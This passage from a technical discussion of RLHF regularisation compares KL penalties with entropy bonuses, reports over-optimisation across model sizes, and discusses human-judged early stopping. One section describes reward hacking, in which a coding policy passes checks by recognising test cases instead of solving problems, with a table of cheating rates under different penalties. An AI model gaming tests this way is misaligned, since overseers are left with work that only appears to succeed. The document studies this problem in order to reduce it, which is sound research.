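The benefit grew quickly as fear increased from zero, then levelled off at moderate values. Zou and colleagues chose the fear level θ by tuning it on a separate set of prompts, without using an error rate. The figures above are for answers written by the original model. When policies trained with two noise-tolerant versions of DPO wrote the answers instead, cautious picking raised the average human score from 7.80 to 8.03 for one policy and left it almost unchanged for the other, at 8.15 against 8.17. Zou and colleagues never trained a policy to maximise the pessimistic value, so their results don't show how well that value holds up when training pushes a policy to exploit its errors.

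### One penalty for three model sizes

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which does not use a reference policy. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

Every model with an entropy bonus over-optimised at the learning rate where KL-penalised training worked. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did equally well without the bonus. The middle-sized model still over-optimised at every setting tried and ended up no better than before training.

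The difference between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus makes sense if they are meant to guard against reward error. The KL penalty grows when a policy drifts towards text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. The entropy bonus rewards the policy more for text it is unlikely to write, whether or not the reward model was trained on anything similar.

The runs also bear on the choice between fixing β and fixing δ. At similar divergences, the 1B and 6.9B models with an entropy bonus were still fine while the 2.8B model had collapsed, so no single δ would have suited all three. The KL-penalised runs used normalised rewards and the same β of 0.05 at every size, and all stayed stable, although the largest model moved only a little. With only one run per setting, this at most suggests that a fixed β carries over between model sizes better than a fixed δ.

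Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, but they held the reward model fixed while changing the policy. In the Pythia experiments, each reward model started from the fine-tuned language model, so it presumably changed with policy size too. That may explain the differences in usable KL.

The same paper couldn't reproduce Huang and colleagues' results with a chi-squared penalty, which is a reason to be careful about the large advantage over DPO they reported at a small β.

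### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer. The reasoning models trained without a KL penalty had rewards based on such checks, and less caution is needed if these rewards are more reliable. But teams also give other reasons for dropping the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a 2025 project by Yu and others that removed it because a large divergence from the reference model needn't be suppressed if it helps the model reason. Researchers also leave the penalty out when they distrust the reward, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs, so its absence isn't a reliable sign of trust.

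A checkable reward can also fail to match what people want. For example, a program may pass every test by recognising the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of each passing answer relative to any failing one by e^(1/β). Real solutions and cheats therefore stay in the same proportion to each other as under the reference policy, and the risk of cheating depends on how often that policy really solves the problem.

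| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions under the reference policy | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cheats under the reference policy | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cheats at β = 0.1 | 1% | 87% |
| Cheats at β = 0.2 | 1% | 13% |

Doubling β removes most of the cheating on the harder problem, and on the easier one the policy still passes 94% of the time. So there is a good case for a smaller penalty where the model already finds honest solutions fairly often, but not where it almost never does. Those harder problems are also where a team has most to gain from letting the policy move further from the reference model. Without any penalty, the objective doesn't preserve the original proportions of honest and cheating solutions. It rewards all passing answers equally, so training may settle on whichever kind it reaches first.

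### Letting people decide when to stop

If a KL penalty mostly acts as an early stop, a developer could look for the stopping point directly. She could save copies of the policy during training and ask people to compare the copies' answers, using judgements that were not used to fit the reward model. The peaks in the regret benchmark came from a similar search that used a gold model as the judge. Stiennon and colleagues came closest to doing this with human judges, who compared summarisers trained at different penalties.

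This search needs only a few saved copies because of the shape of the curve. Suppose the developer saves copies at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats. If the peak lies in that range and the curve for reinforcement learning holds, the nearest copy has at least 98% of the peak gain.

Telling the copies apart takes more comparisons. Suppose that at the peak the policy beats the reference policy 73% of the time, a gain of 1 in log-odds. It has lost 0.08 of that gain at twice the peak KL and 0.39 at four times the peak KL. We can use the formula for a shift in a single gap, p ≈ Φ(−d√n/4), where d is now the size of the loss. For an error probability of 0.1, detecting the larger loss takes about 180 comparisons and detecting the smaller takes about 4,600. Both numbers would be higher if answers from the same copy varied a lot in quality. A few hundred judgements per pair of copies would therefore catch serious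 over-optimisation, and the losses they missed would be small.

This comparison is well suited to detecting errors. The developer has two definite policies to compare, people judge the answers she would actually release, and choosing among only five copies leaves little room for selection bias. She can also set β low enough for training to pass the peak, then return to an earlier copy once people prefer it.

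Labellers who reward copying would still reward it here, so some of the judgements should come from people who know what to look for. Rare faults are even harder to catch. If a policy gives a disastrous answer once in a thousand times, a sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none, and the developer would need some other reason to have stopped earlier.
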